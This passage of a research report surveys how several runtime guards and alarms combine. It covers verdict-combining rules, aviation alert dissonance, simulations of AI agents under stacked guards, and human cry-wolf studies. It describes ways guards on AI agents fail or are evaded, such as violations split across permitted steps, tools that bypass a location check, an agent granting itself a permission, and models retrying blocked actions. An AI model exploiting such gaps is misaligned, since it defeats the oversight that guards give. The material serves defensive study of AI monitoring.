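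The remedy depends on the set of guards. The four camera guards cannot all run together, but a user could activate the one that unlocks the camera and the one that ends face detection, since those two are compatible. For the media player, a developer could replace both guards with one that always stops the player before releasing it. Every app follows the same life cycle, so the check does not have to be repeated for each app.

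### Rules for settling conflicting verdicts

Many systems settle conflicts while they run, usually by giving one guard priority. Riganelli and colleagues describe a case in which this causes a new problem. One guard takes the microphone away from an app when the user pauses the app, and gives it back when the user resumes. If a guard with higher priority prevents the return, the first guard completes only half of its correction, so the app resumes without a microphone and may fail.

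Priorities also fail to detect indirect conflicts. On Android, releasing the media recorder also releases the microphone, so a guard for the recorder can undo what a guard for the microphone did, even if the two never react to the same event.

Access control, which decides who may open a file or use a service, has simpler verdicts and a standard set of rules for combining them. XACML, a widely used standard language for access policies, lets an administrator choose among several of these rules. The table lists the main ones.

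| XACML rule | One policy permits, another denies | No policy applies |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | No decision |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | No decision |
| First-applicable | Whichever policy comes first in the list | No decision |
| Only-one-applicable | Error | No decision |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |

Deny-overrides suits cases in which a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal. Permit-overrides lets an administrator grant exceptions, such as letting a doctor open any patient's record in an emergency. First-applicable is easy to follow but makes the order of the list part of the policy, so someone who inserts a rule near the top may disable rules below it. Only-one-applicable treats any overlap between policies as a mistake for a person to fix.

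These rules work only for verdicts that permit or deny. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022) surveys systems that also impose obligations and lists conflict detection and resolution among their requirements. In one of its examples, a marketing company may download customer data but must delete it within ten days. If another policy required the company to keep the same data for a year, deny-overrides would not resolve the conflict, because neither policy denies anything.

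Polymer, which Bauer, Ligatti and Walker built for Java programs, can combine a wider range of responses. Each policy first suggests a response, such as accepting the action, replacing it, inserting something before it or halting the program. A higher-level policy, called a combinator, then chooses between the suggestions. One combinator takes the most severe suggestion, and another lets a chosen policy override the rest. A policy updates its own records only after the system has followed its suggestion, so it does not record a rejected correction as having happened. But as Riganelli and colleagues point out, such combinators deal only with guards that react to the same action, so they would not catch the conflict between the recorder and the microphone.

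### The most restrictive verdict

Many designers avoid these choices by always applying the strictest verdict. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, prove two useful facts about this rule. In their system, each policy examines an event in the work of a group of AI agents and returns one of four verdicts, ranked allow, flag, quarantine and deny. The combined verdict is the highest of them:

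V(e) = max(v₁(e), v₂(e), …, vₙ(e))

The maximum does not depend on the order of evaluation, so the policies can run in any sequence or all at once. Adding a policy can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged but never lower it, so Pathak and Jain conclude that adding policies never weakens enforcement.

The proof holds for harmless events as well as dangerous ones, so adding a policy can raise the number of false blocks but never lower it. As with Claude Code's refusal rules, a new policy that returns "allow" cannot lift an existing block.

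Other ways of combining verdicts lack this guarantee. If two of three guards refuse an action, a majority rule blocks it, but adding two guards that approve it would let it through. Even deny-overrides can become more permissive when a system refuses requests that no policy covers, because adding a policy that permits such a request turns the refusal into an approval.

Less drastic verdicts can reduce the harm from false alarms. When Pathak and Jain removed the intermediate responses from their system and left only "allow" and "deny", the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. They attribute the increase to borderline cases, which the system now had to deny outright.

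The guarantee applies to each event separately, and a stricter verdict on one event can make the whole run less safe. Suppose an agent copies customer records to a temporary file and deletes the file when it finishes. A new policy that forbids deletions leaves the records exposed, although no verdict has become weaker. The guarantee also requires verdicts that can be ranked by strictness. Neither "stop the player" nor "release the player" is stricter than the other, and the same problem arises with guards that rewrite an AI agent's action.

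### Alerts that disagree

Alarms can also contradict each other, and then a person has to choose between them. Aviation researchers have studied this because cockpits gained new warning systems but kept the old ones. *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) discusses two systems that warn pilots about terrain: the ground proximity warning system and a later enhanced version that works independently of it. Engineers designed the enhanced system to warn first, so pilots learn to expect an alert from it alone and treat it as an early warning, even though the two systems seem to conflict.

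The conflict is real when the alerts require incompatible actions. One system may command a climb while another commands a descent, similar to the contradictory instructions before the 2002 collision over Überlingen. Alerts that look alike can also conflict. In one of Kuchar's examples, a warning system is designed for the pilot to respond with a climbing turn, while TCAS, which helps aircraft avoid each other, commands a climb. TCAS calculates its climb for an aircraft that is not turning, so a pilot who turns may not gain enough height to clear the other aircraft.

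*Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems* (Song) uses the term dissonance for alerts that suggest different levels of threat or different responses. *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) identifies sensor errors and differences in logic as the two main causes.

Differences in logic can cause dissonance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a distance system alerts when an obstacle is less than 1,000 metres away, and a time system alerts when a collision is less than 30 seconds away. At 20 metres a second, 30 seconds corresponds to 600 metres, so only the distance system alerts between 1,000 and 600 metres. At 50 metres a second, 30 seconds corresponds to 1,500 metres, so the time system alerts first. Even with better sensors, the two would agree at all distances only at about 33 metres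 a second.

Sensor errors can make two systems disagree even when their logic is identical. Suppose each gives an alert when it measures an obstacle within 1,000 metres, and their measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 50 metres. When the obstacle is exactly 1,000 metres away, each has an even chance of giving an alert, so they disagree half the time. At 1,100 metres they disagree about 4% of the time. Song developed methods for estimating how much each cause of disagreement contributes, which helps a designer decide whether to change the thresholds or buy better sensors.

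Most disagreements do no harm, so designers need to know which ones could lead to an accident. A companion paper, Song and Kuchar (2003), *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. avoidance and mitigation*, starts from the dangerous outcomes and works backwards to find every situation that could lead to them. Dissonance is dangerous when it occurs in one of these situations. A designer can then change the alert thresholds or how the operator or controller responds. Song applied the method to TCAS and a proposed system for resolving conflicts earlier, and found which manoeuvres the new system could recommend without contradicting TCAS.

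Kuchar lists simpler options. Designers can switch one system off during the phase of flight that the other covers, or assign each hazard to only one of the two. Both options require a handover, which can go wrong if one system gives an alert just before passing the hazard to the other, which detects no threat. Designers can also have one system only describe the situation while the other gives commands, as with the two terrain systems. Kuchar noted in 1998 that designers had little operating experience to guide these choices and that the handover problems were largely hypothetical.

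### What the models leave out

Ligatti and colleagues list several ways a real system may violate a proof's assumptions. A guard may be unable to observe an action, for example because the program accesses hardware directly. It may be unable to insert an action that needs a password it doesn't have, or to respond fast enough in a system with strict deadlines. The program may also tamper with the guard. Suppressing an action can cause a further problem if the program continues as though the action had taken place. For example, if a guard silently drops a command to save a file, the program may later try to read a file that does not exist.

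In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) designed guards, in the form of edit automata, for the small computers that run pumps and valves in industrial plants. They proved that the guards are sound and transparent and do not cause the controllers to get stuck. The guards can correct commands from controllers that malicious software has taken over, but Lanotte and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the sensors or with their signals on the network. If an attacker falsified a tank's level at the sensor, a guard could approve a dangerous command because it matched the false reading.

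Statistical guards do not fit these models well. An edit automaton always recognises the action it is meant to stop, but a classifier sometimes misses it. With the 17% miss rate of Anthropic's classifier, a guard has about a 39% chance of catching all of five independent violations. Pathak and Jain's proof that the order of evaluation does not matter assumes that a policy always gives the same verdict on the same event, which a language model may not do.

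Pathak and Jain derived an upper limit on how often their system wrongly quarantines an agent, assuming that noise in the data is independent. With 2% of the data corrupted by noise and a false alarm rate of 1.1%, the limit is 3.08%. The actual rate exceeded this limit in 15.62% of 10,000 simulations, which they traced to errors that tended to occur together. They then raised the limit to allow for correlation, but the rate still exceeded it in about 4% of the simulations with correlated noise.

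A conflict found by a model check is easier to confirm than the absence of one. Riganelli and colleagues reproduced on a real device all five conflicts they had found, but no single test could show that the other five sets of guards never interfere. They also left timing out of their model, so guards that passed the check could still slow an app down enough to annoy its users.

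## Simulated AI agents under several guards

In simulations, researchers often replace the agent's live language model with a script or a recording so that they can test different sets of guards on the same decisions. Simulations can show that a conflict occurs in running code as well as in a proof. They also produce counts, but many of these follow directly from the test setup.

### An approval that no longer applies

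Besanson's example of an order that changes after approval comes from a simulation that uses real retail data with artificial errors. The spending guard caps the value of any order the agent may place on its own, and the budget guard limits total cost and carbon emissions. The evidence guard checks data quality. It can replace a bad unit cost with a trusted one and let the order continue, much as an edit automaton replaces one action with another.

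In one simulated decision, a bad unit cost gave the order a value of 31.06. The cap was 35.54, so the order passed the spending guard. The evidence guard then substituted the trusted unit cost, which raised the value to 40.02, or 4.48 above the cap. If each guard checks only the original order, the agent places an order that it has no authority to place. If the spending guard checks the corrected order, it refers the decision to a person. When a bad unit cost is too high, a single check can instead block an order that would be within the cap once corrected.

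Over 30 runs, checking once and rechecking after correction led to different outcomes on an average of 207.5 decisions per run, about 2% of the total. That figure is weak evidence about real systems, because Besanson set a separate cap for each corrected order, halfway between its values before and after correction, so every correction that raised an order's value pushed it over the cap. With a fixed cap of 150, none of the 20 decisions that Besanson lists as examples would have gone wrong.

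Guards that change actions also exist outside this simulation. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes one that searches for an edit to an agent's command that preserves the user's intent, then proves that the edited command meets the guard's own rules. That proof does not cover the rules of any other guard that checked the original command. NVIDIA advises against running guards in parallel when they alter the input, which suggests that suppliers take such problems seriously.

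### Correcting first, then checking again

Besanson's remedy is to finish all corrections before collecting any final verdicts. The evidence guard corrects the order, the system recalculates every figure that depends on the correction, and then all the guards check the revised order. The strictest response decides the outcome, as under deny-overrides. In the example above, the spending guard would give its final verdict on the revised order, worth 40.02.

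An audit of all 30 runs found no completed order that broke a guard's rules. The audit applied the same guards to the same data, so it confirms that the software followed the procedure but doesn't test whether the rules were right. The procedure never blocked an order that was error-free, authorised and within budget.

The guarantee depends on seven assumptions. Each guard must always give the same answer to the same input. Corrections must eventually stop, repeating one must change nothing further, and the replacement value must itself pass the evidence guard. The system must recalculate every dependent figure, and every relevant guard must check the final version. Nothing the guards rely on may change between that check and the action.

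Some of these conditions are hard to meet with AI agents. Language models that serve as guards may not meet the first. When several agents share a budget, one agent can spend the money just after another agent's order has passed its last check.

Rechecking everything also takes more work than rerunning only the guards whose inputs have changed. Besanson still recommends the full recheck if designers don't have a complete, stable list of which figures each guard uses.

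### Two corrections in different orders

In a weekly version of the simulation, the budget guard can also make corrections. When an order exceeds the budget, the guard cuts the quantity to the largest that fits both the cost and carbon limits, instead of refusing the order. Besanson tried both sequences of correction on 243 combinations of quantity, bad unit cost, trusted unit cost, cost budget and carbon budget. The two sequences gave different results in 86 of them (35%).

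In one combination, the agent tries to order 10 units using an incorrect unit cost of 5. The trusted unit cost is 10, and the budget is 60. If the evidence guard runs first, it corrects the unit cost, which raises the order's value from 50 to 100, and the budget guard then cuts the order to 5 units worth 50. If the budget guard runs first, it makes no change because the order's value of 50 is within budget. The evidence guard then corrects the unit cost, which raises the value to 100 and puts the order 40 over budget.

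A final check by every guard would stop that order, so the wrong sequence need not lead to overspending. The agent would still go without the 5 units it could have ordered under the other sequence.

Besanson therefore always runs the evidence guard first, and argues that organisations should treat the sequence as part of their policy and record it. Besanson leaves open the case of three or more corrections, where a fixed sequence may not be enough because a later correction can recreate a problem that an earlier one solved.

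### Errors among the trusted values

Rechecking does not help if the trusted value is itself wrong. The evidence guard replaces bad data with values it has recently accepted and stored. It can detect data that are out of date, contradictory or malformed, but not a wrong figure that looks plausible, so it accepts and stores such a figure. When a later record for the same product contains an error that the guard does detect, the guard replaces that error with the wrong figure it stored earlier.

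In Besanson's daily ordering simulation, this happened 14.7 times per run on average, and at least once in every run. Besanson tried trusting a new value only after three consistent readings in a row, which cut the average to 0.2, and using the median of the last three values, which cut it to 1.8. Both remedies work best against isolated errors. Neither would work if a supplier's system sent the same wrong price three times, and both would delay the use of a genuine new price.

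A guard can also fail when it relies on a value from the agent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested a guard that blocks an action if a record has changed since the agent read it. In one setup, the guard took the record's version number from the agent's request. Small language models sometimes wrote the wrong number, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. When the software recorded the version number itself, no decisions led to unsafe changes.

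### The union limit on coverage

Correcting and rechecking cannot make a set of guards recognise a danger that none of its members can recognise. Suppose that the first guard fires on a set of cases D₁, the second on D₂, and so on. If the system acts only when at least one guard fires, it can act only on cases in

D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ

which is the union of those sets. A voting rule that needs several guards to fire will act on fewer cases still.

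Besanson calls this a tautology, but it is easy to forget when a system has many guards. In one run with eight types of data error, the evidence guard caught every instance of five types. No guard caught the other three, two of which Besanson already knew to be uncovered. The spending and budget guards added nothing because they were not built to detect bad data.

The limit applies to guards that share only their verdicts. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a system of roughly this design. It selects the guards relevant to each event, runs them in parallel and passes their verdicts to a separate component that enforces the result. Guards that share scores can do better. If two guards each score an action's risk at 0.4 and fire only at 0.5, neither fires, but a rule that acts when the scores total 0.7 would catch it. Guards can also share facts, which matters most when a violation consists of several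 steps.

### Violations spread over permitted steps

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each step is permitted but the sequence breaks a rule. An AI agent plans medical evacuation flights in a war zone. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may cross the front line only if everything on board has a medical purpose. The agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft. The violation occurs only when the aircraft is beyond the line, still marked and carrying non-medical cargo.

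Three guards each supply one of these facts. A location guard tracks the aircraft, a timing guard keeps a history of permissions and markings, and a text guard reads the description of the cargo. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues let all three read the same record of events. The location guard's information activates the rule once the aircraft crosses the line, and the other two guards determine whether the flight breaks it. If the guards shared only verdicts, the location guard would have to either raise an alarm on every crossing, including lawful ones, or stay silent.

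This doesn't contradict the union limit, because the combined rule is in effect a new guard with access to all three facts. Designers still have to think of the rule and write it.

The researchers tested the guards on nine attacks, each of which aimed at a forbidden outcome, and nine harmless runs.

| Guards in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 (100%) | 0 of 9 |
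| Any one of the three | 7 of 9 (78%) | 0 of 9 |
| Location and timing | 5 of 9 (56%) | 0 of 9 |
| Timing and text | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 9 |
| Location and text | 3 of 9 (33%) | 0 of 9 |
| All three, doubtful cases go to a person | 1 of 9 (11%) | 0 of 9 |
| All three, doubtful cases refused | 0 of 9 (0%) | 0 of 9 |
| One guard that checks each action without any history | 6 of 9 (67%) | 3 of 9 |

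The guard in the last row does not use history, so it cannot check whether someone has already given permission. As a result, it blocks legitimate work and still misses most of the attacks. However, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues built this guard themselves for comparison and did not test any published product.

Successful attacks fell from nine to none, but most of that improvement did not require combining evidence from several guards. The text guard also labels sensitive records, and the other two guards need those labels to apply some of their rules. When the researchers supplied the labels to every guard, eight of the nine attacks could each be caught by at least one guard on its own. Supplying them to the location and timing guards alone cut successful attacks from five to three. Only a third of refusals relied on evidence from two or more guards. Much of the benefit therefore came from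 covering different dangers and sharing labels, and a smaller part came from rules like the one for medical flights.

The same team wrote the attacks and the rules, and they acknowledge that this tends to make the rules look more effective than they are. A second set of scenarios about military supplies gave identical results, but it adds little independent evidence because the team deliberately copied the structure of the first set.

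Guards also cover only the actions that pass through them. Late in the study, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found that three tools could place a record somewhere without triggering the location check, and that the agent could grant itself a permission that a rule required. They fixed both faults and repeated all their measurements, but could not be sure that they had found every such fault.

### What zero false alarms can establish

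No false alarms in nine harmless runs is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n when n is larger than about 30. The table gives the exact limits.

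| Harmless runs with no false alarm | Upper limit on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 190 | 1.6% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and also applies to subgroups of patients.

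Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues used a slightly different formula and reported an upper limit of 29.9% on the false alarm rate for their nine runs. They then generated 400 runs for each set of scenarios by randomly varying details such as distances, delays and permissions. Again there were no false alarms, and they reported an upper limit of 2.0%, which implies about 190 harmless runs. At a 2.0% rate, a system with 1,000 harmless runs a day would raise 20 false alarms daily. If the harmless runs were evenly divided among the seven families of scenario, each family had only about 27, and the upper limit for any one family would be about 10%.

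How thoroughly the runs test for false alarms matters as well as their number. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For example, an early version of the guards for medical flights passed all nine harmless runs but refused all 33 generated runs in which the agent had obtained permission before opening a legitimate data feed. Two parts of the software looked up the same permission under different names, so one of them could not find it. None of the nine designed runs could have revealed this fault.

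The researchers corrected the fault and then found no false alarms on runs from the same generator. That result cannot rule out faults in situations that the generator never produces. The 3/n limit applies to real use only if the test runs resemble real use.

### Harmless work that guards interrupt

A run can also count as free of false alarms even though the guards made it harder to complete. In a small test with a live language model, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found that the guards refused an average of 4.6 commands per harmless episode and 2.4 per episode with a planted malicious instruction. The researchers do not count these refusals as false alarms in the earlier sense, because the agent could look for another way to finish. The averages are rough because each condition had only 12 episodes.

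They measured the guards' effect on task completion more carefully with a scripted planner that did not take the rules into account. Over 400 episodes, the guards cut violations from 77% to zero, while the share of episodes in which the planner delivered the patient's record fell from 100% to 85%. In all the failed episodes, no permitted destination was reachable, so the rule itself prevented the deliveries, not mistakes by the guards.

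Guards did much worse on recordings of ordinary agent tasks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recordings from AgentDojo, a public test of how well agents resist planted instructions. Each rule requires an approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. At least one rule fired in 36 of 123 harmless runs, which is the 29.3% false alarm rate that *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites for formal monitors. The 95% confidence interval is 22% to 38%.

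The recordings contained no approvals, because the user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone. A rule against payments without approval therefore applied to every payment. The 29.3% is in effect the share of harmless tasks that include a risky type of action, and it ranged from 11% for travel tasks to 79% for banking. It would probably be lower where agents ask before acting. In a separate collection of 1,980 recordings, where the policy required the user's confirmation, 52.5% contained an approval before the agent changed anything.

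Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues conclude that the general rules could select runs for human review but should not block actions. More specific rules did better. A payments rule that fires only if the payee is missing from earlier account data fired on 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for the general payments rule, though it caught 70% of successful attacks instead of 79%. Those false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the specific rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none.

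The specific rule also has a weakness, because an attacker who can write to the record may be able to make a new payee look familiar. The researchers stopped the attacks they tried by trusting only payees that came from a lookup the agent had made itself. The original and improved rules gave identical results on recordings without such an attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

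Other false alarms come from guards that treat any change as dangerous. Suppose an agent has read that a dataset passed its checks and is about to publish it. If someone then adds an audit note, the agent's information is out of date but publishing is still safe, whereas it would be unsafe to publish if someone had withdrawn the approval. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compares three guards on 16 such operations in a real database. The trials for each guard include 1,600 in which the change was harmless.

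| Guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Decisions that ended in safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The safety conditions no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

All three guards prevented every action that broke the listed safety conditions. The guard that checked those conditions was clearly the least intrusive, but it missed all five hazards that the list left out. The two cruder guards blocked three of the five, because those three happened to change the record. A guard that fires on any change causes many false alarms, but it can catch some unlisted hazards.

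The wording of a refusal also affects what an agent does next. Four small language models were told that a guard had blocked an action that had become unsafe. When they were told only that the record had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy, they tried the action again in 48% of cases. This fell to 27% with an up-to-date copy, and to 1.6% when they were also told which condition had failed. Several guards that refuse actions without useful explanations could therefore face many repeated attempts, each another chance for an unsafe action to get through.

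### From mechanism to frequency

These simulations are good evidence that the mechanisms exist. One worked example is enough to prove that a correction can invalidate an approval, or that the order of two corrections can change the result. How often this happens in the simulations depends on quantities that the researchers chose.

The frequency with which corrections invalidate approvals is the share of actions that guards correct, multiplied by the share of those corrections that push the action past another guard's limit. In the run that Besanson describes in detail, the evidence guard corrected 439 of 10,164 orders, though this number depends on how many errors Besanson added. Of those corrections, 239 raised the order's value, and all 239 crossed the limit because of where the caps were set. If only one in 50 of these increases had crossed it, the run would have had about five invalid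 approvals.

The outcomes of applying corrections in different sequences are just as sensitive to the choice of test cases. The two sequences gave different results on 35% of the 243 combinations in the grid, but on 75% of 200 combinations that Besanson drew at random from the same ranges. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real orders would be affected.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* gives the clearest comparison between forced and unforced conditions. One of its guards checks an action and then carries it out, with a short gap between the two steps. When the researchers forced every change into that gap, 45.5% of decisions had unsafe results, the same as with no guard. When changes arrived at random times, the figure was never above 0.2%. Another guard blocks an action if the record has changed. The share of attempts it blocked unnecessarily rose from 4.8% to 45.5% as the researchers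 raised the share of harmless changes from 10% to 70%. To predict either problem, an operator would need logs of how often the relevant data change, when they change, and how many of those changes matter.

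## Experiments on how people respond to frequent alarms

Many guards leave the final decision to a person, so their value depends on how that person responds after dozens of earlier alarms. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1980s, mostly by giving volunteers alarms of known reliability and counting how many they answer.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of response to warnings after too many false ones. Researchers often trace the name to 1984 work by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock and studied how false alarms affected both their fear and their efforts to protect themselves. In one version, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to act. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then looked for ways to separate the effect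 on fear from the effect on action, since someone who has become less afraid may still take the precaution.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested people in conditions closer to ordinary work than the threat of a shock. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an urgent sound from an aircraft cockpit.

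About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those whose alarms were true a quarter of the time answered about a quarter of them. The other 10% answered all or none. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports that this minority ignored the alarms when 25% were true and answered all of them when 75% were true. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation on which the paper is based, adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

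Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them reacts correctly 75% of the time. A person who answers a random 75% reacts correctly in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 of cases, or 62.5%. When only 25% of alarms are true, a person who matches ignores three quarters of the real dangers.

The best choice depends on what the two mistakes cost. If answering a false alarm costs c and ignoring a true one costs h, a person should answer every alarm when the precision p satisfies

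p > c / (c + h)

and otherwise answer none. If ignoring a true alarm is nine times as costly as answering a false one, it pays to answer them all as long as more than 10% are true. Most of the students in Bliss's experiment did neither, so their behaviour was not simply a sensible response to unreliable alarms.

The effect shrinks when people can check an alarm before deciding. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), in which volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant and between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When volunteers could not check alarms, many ignored those of low precision, and some ignored nearly all of them when precision was 50% or less. They ignored far fewer when they could look up the true state of the plant, even if checking took more effort. When their other task became more demanding, they ignored alarms again. People in busy control rooms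 may therefore ignore alarms that they have the means to check but not the time.

### Compliance and reliance

A guard also affects what people do while it is silent. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency to hold off as long as there is no alarm. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance. If a bedside monitor never misses an emergency, a nurse can safely leave the room while it is quiet, however many of its alarms are false.

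Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials that counted. Some students had no aid, and the others had one that spoke an alert. Two of the aids were wrong in 40% of trials, one through false alarms alone and the other through misses alone. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

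| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.88 s |

Misses did not reduce students' compliance with alarms. When the aid prone to misses sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid. With the aid prone to false alarms, they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still agreed with 35% of its false alarms.

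Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by the steering error on the joystick task in the seconds before any failure or alarm. A student who relied on the aid could ignore the gauge during that time and steer well. The average error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the aid prone to false alarms, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two faulty aids could be due to chance. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its users did not need to watch the gauge while the aid was silent, but they seem to have watched it anyway. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

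Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, the false alarms interrupted people more often. Second, they were easier to notice than misses, which may have led people to distrust the aid in general. Third, people may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. Dixon and colleagues doubt the third reason because decisions became slower, but it deserves more weight than they give it. This aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start, so anyone could predict that an alert was coming. The groups were also small, with eight students in each and one later excluded.

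In other experiments, false alarms were not always worse than misses. Schuler describes two by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in which student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft, helped by an aid that was correct 75% of the time. They performed better when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equally common. In a study by Gérard and Manzey (2010), people were more sensitive to misses. When the share of alarms that were true fell from 90% to 70%, people followed about a quarter fewer alarms without checking. Their trust in the aid's silence fell by the same amount when the share of silences that were correct fell only from 98% to 93%.

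### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how reliable an aid must be to be useful. As Schuler recounts, they took 35 results from 20 studies and compared how well people did with and without an aid. A regression line put the break-even point at a reliability of about 70%, below which people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation between results.

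The experiment by Dixon and colleagues only partly fits this estimate. Both of its faulty aids were 60% reliable. People were slower and less accurate with the aid prone to false alarms than with no aid, but the aid prone to misses made no clear difference. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with a reliability of 85% or 96% improved detection, which fits the estimate.

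The 70% figure is easy to misuse because reliability here means the share of all verdicts that are correct, including decisions not to raise an alarm. In laboratory studies danger is usually common, often present in half of the trials, so reliability and precision are fairly close. When danger is rare, precision can be much lower than reliability. The guard in the earlier base-rate calculation is 99% reliable, well above 70%, but its precision is only about 0.9%. People who matched their responses to that precision would ignore almost every alarm.

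Schuler's own analysis of 22 studies treats alarms and silences separately. For every ten-percentage-point increase in precision, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about seven points, and the share they checked fell by about five. People mostly checked alarms when precision was below about 70% and mostly followed them without checking when it was higher. The corresponding threshold for silences was near 60%. Both thresholds are rough, because only three of the studies reported how often people checked alarms and only two reported how often they checked silences.

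### Several guards at once

Nearly all of these experiments give people a single guard of varying quality. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave 36 people two gauges to watch during a simulated drone flight, each with an aid that had its own level of reliability. People seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system, which researchers call system-wide trust, rather than judging each aid separately.

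*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) found much the same with four gauges whose aids were either 70% or 100% reliable. Telling people about the aids and giving them feedback improved overall performance, but they still treated the aids largely as one unit.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) tested eight gauges, with one aid that was 70% reliable and seven that were perfect. The faulty aid's errors reduced both compliance with and reliance on the perfect aids, and false alarms did so more than misses. The average reliability of the eight aids was still about 96%, so even a small share of bad guards can affect how people treat good ones. These results suggest that a noisy new guard takes up people's time with false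 alarms and also makes them slower to believe the existing guards.

Rice worked on all three experiments, so they are not fully independent. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still treats it as an open question whether people who use several automated systems, such as those in a modern car, judge each one separately.

In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007) put 40 drivers in a simulator with warnings for four hazards: a collision ahead, drifting out of the lane to the left, drifting out to the right, and a car approaching fast from behind. Half of the drivers heard a different warning for each hazard, and half heard the same master alarm for all four. Every driver completed two routes with 32 warnings each, of which 24 were true on one route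 and 8 on the other.

The number of sounds made no measurable difference to response times, which averaged 1.079 and 1.078 seconds. The share of true warnings did matter. When most warnings were false, drivers reacted more slowly to a car coming up behind, but not to the other hazards. They also reacted to more of the false warnings, contrary to what the cry-wolf effect would predict. They correctly ignored 60.7% of the false warnings on that route, compared with 98.3% on the route with mostly true warnings. This may be because drivers with only a second or so to act brake or swerve before they look.

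None of these experiments shows how people respond as more guards are added. Cummings and colleagues changed the number of sounds but kept the hazards and the number of warnings the same. The studies of system-wide trust used two, four and eight aids, but in separate experiments with different conditions, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the number of aids. An experiment to measure the effect of adding guards would have to keep each guard's precision fixed, and test both letting the total number of alarms rise and holding it constant.

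### Air traffic controllers

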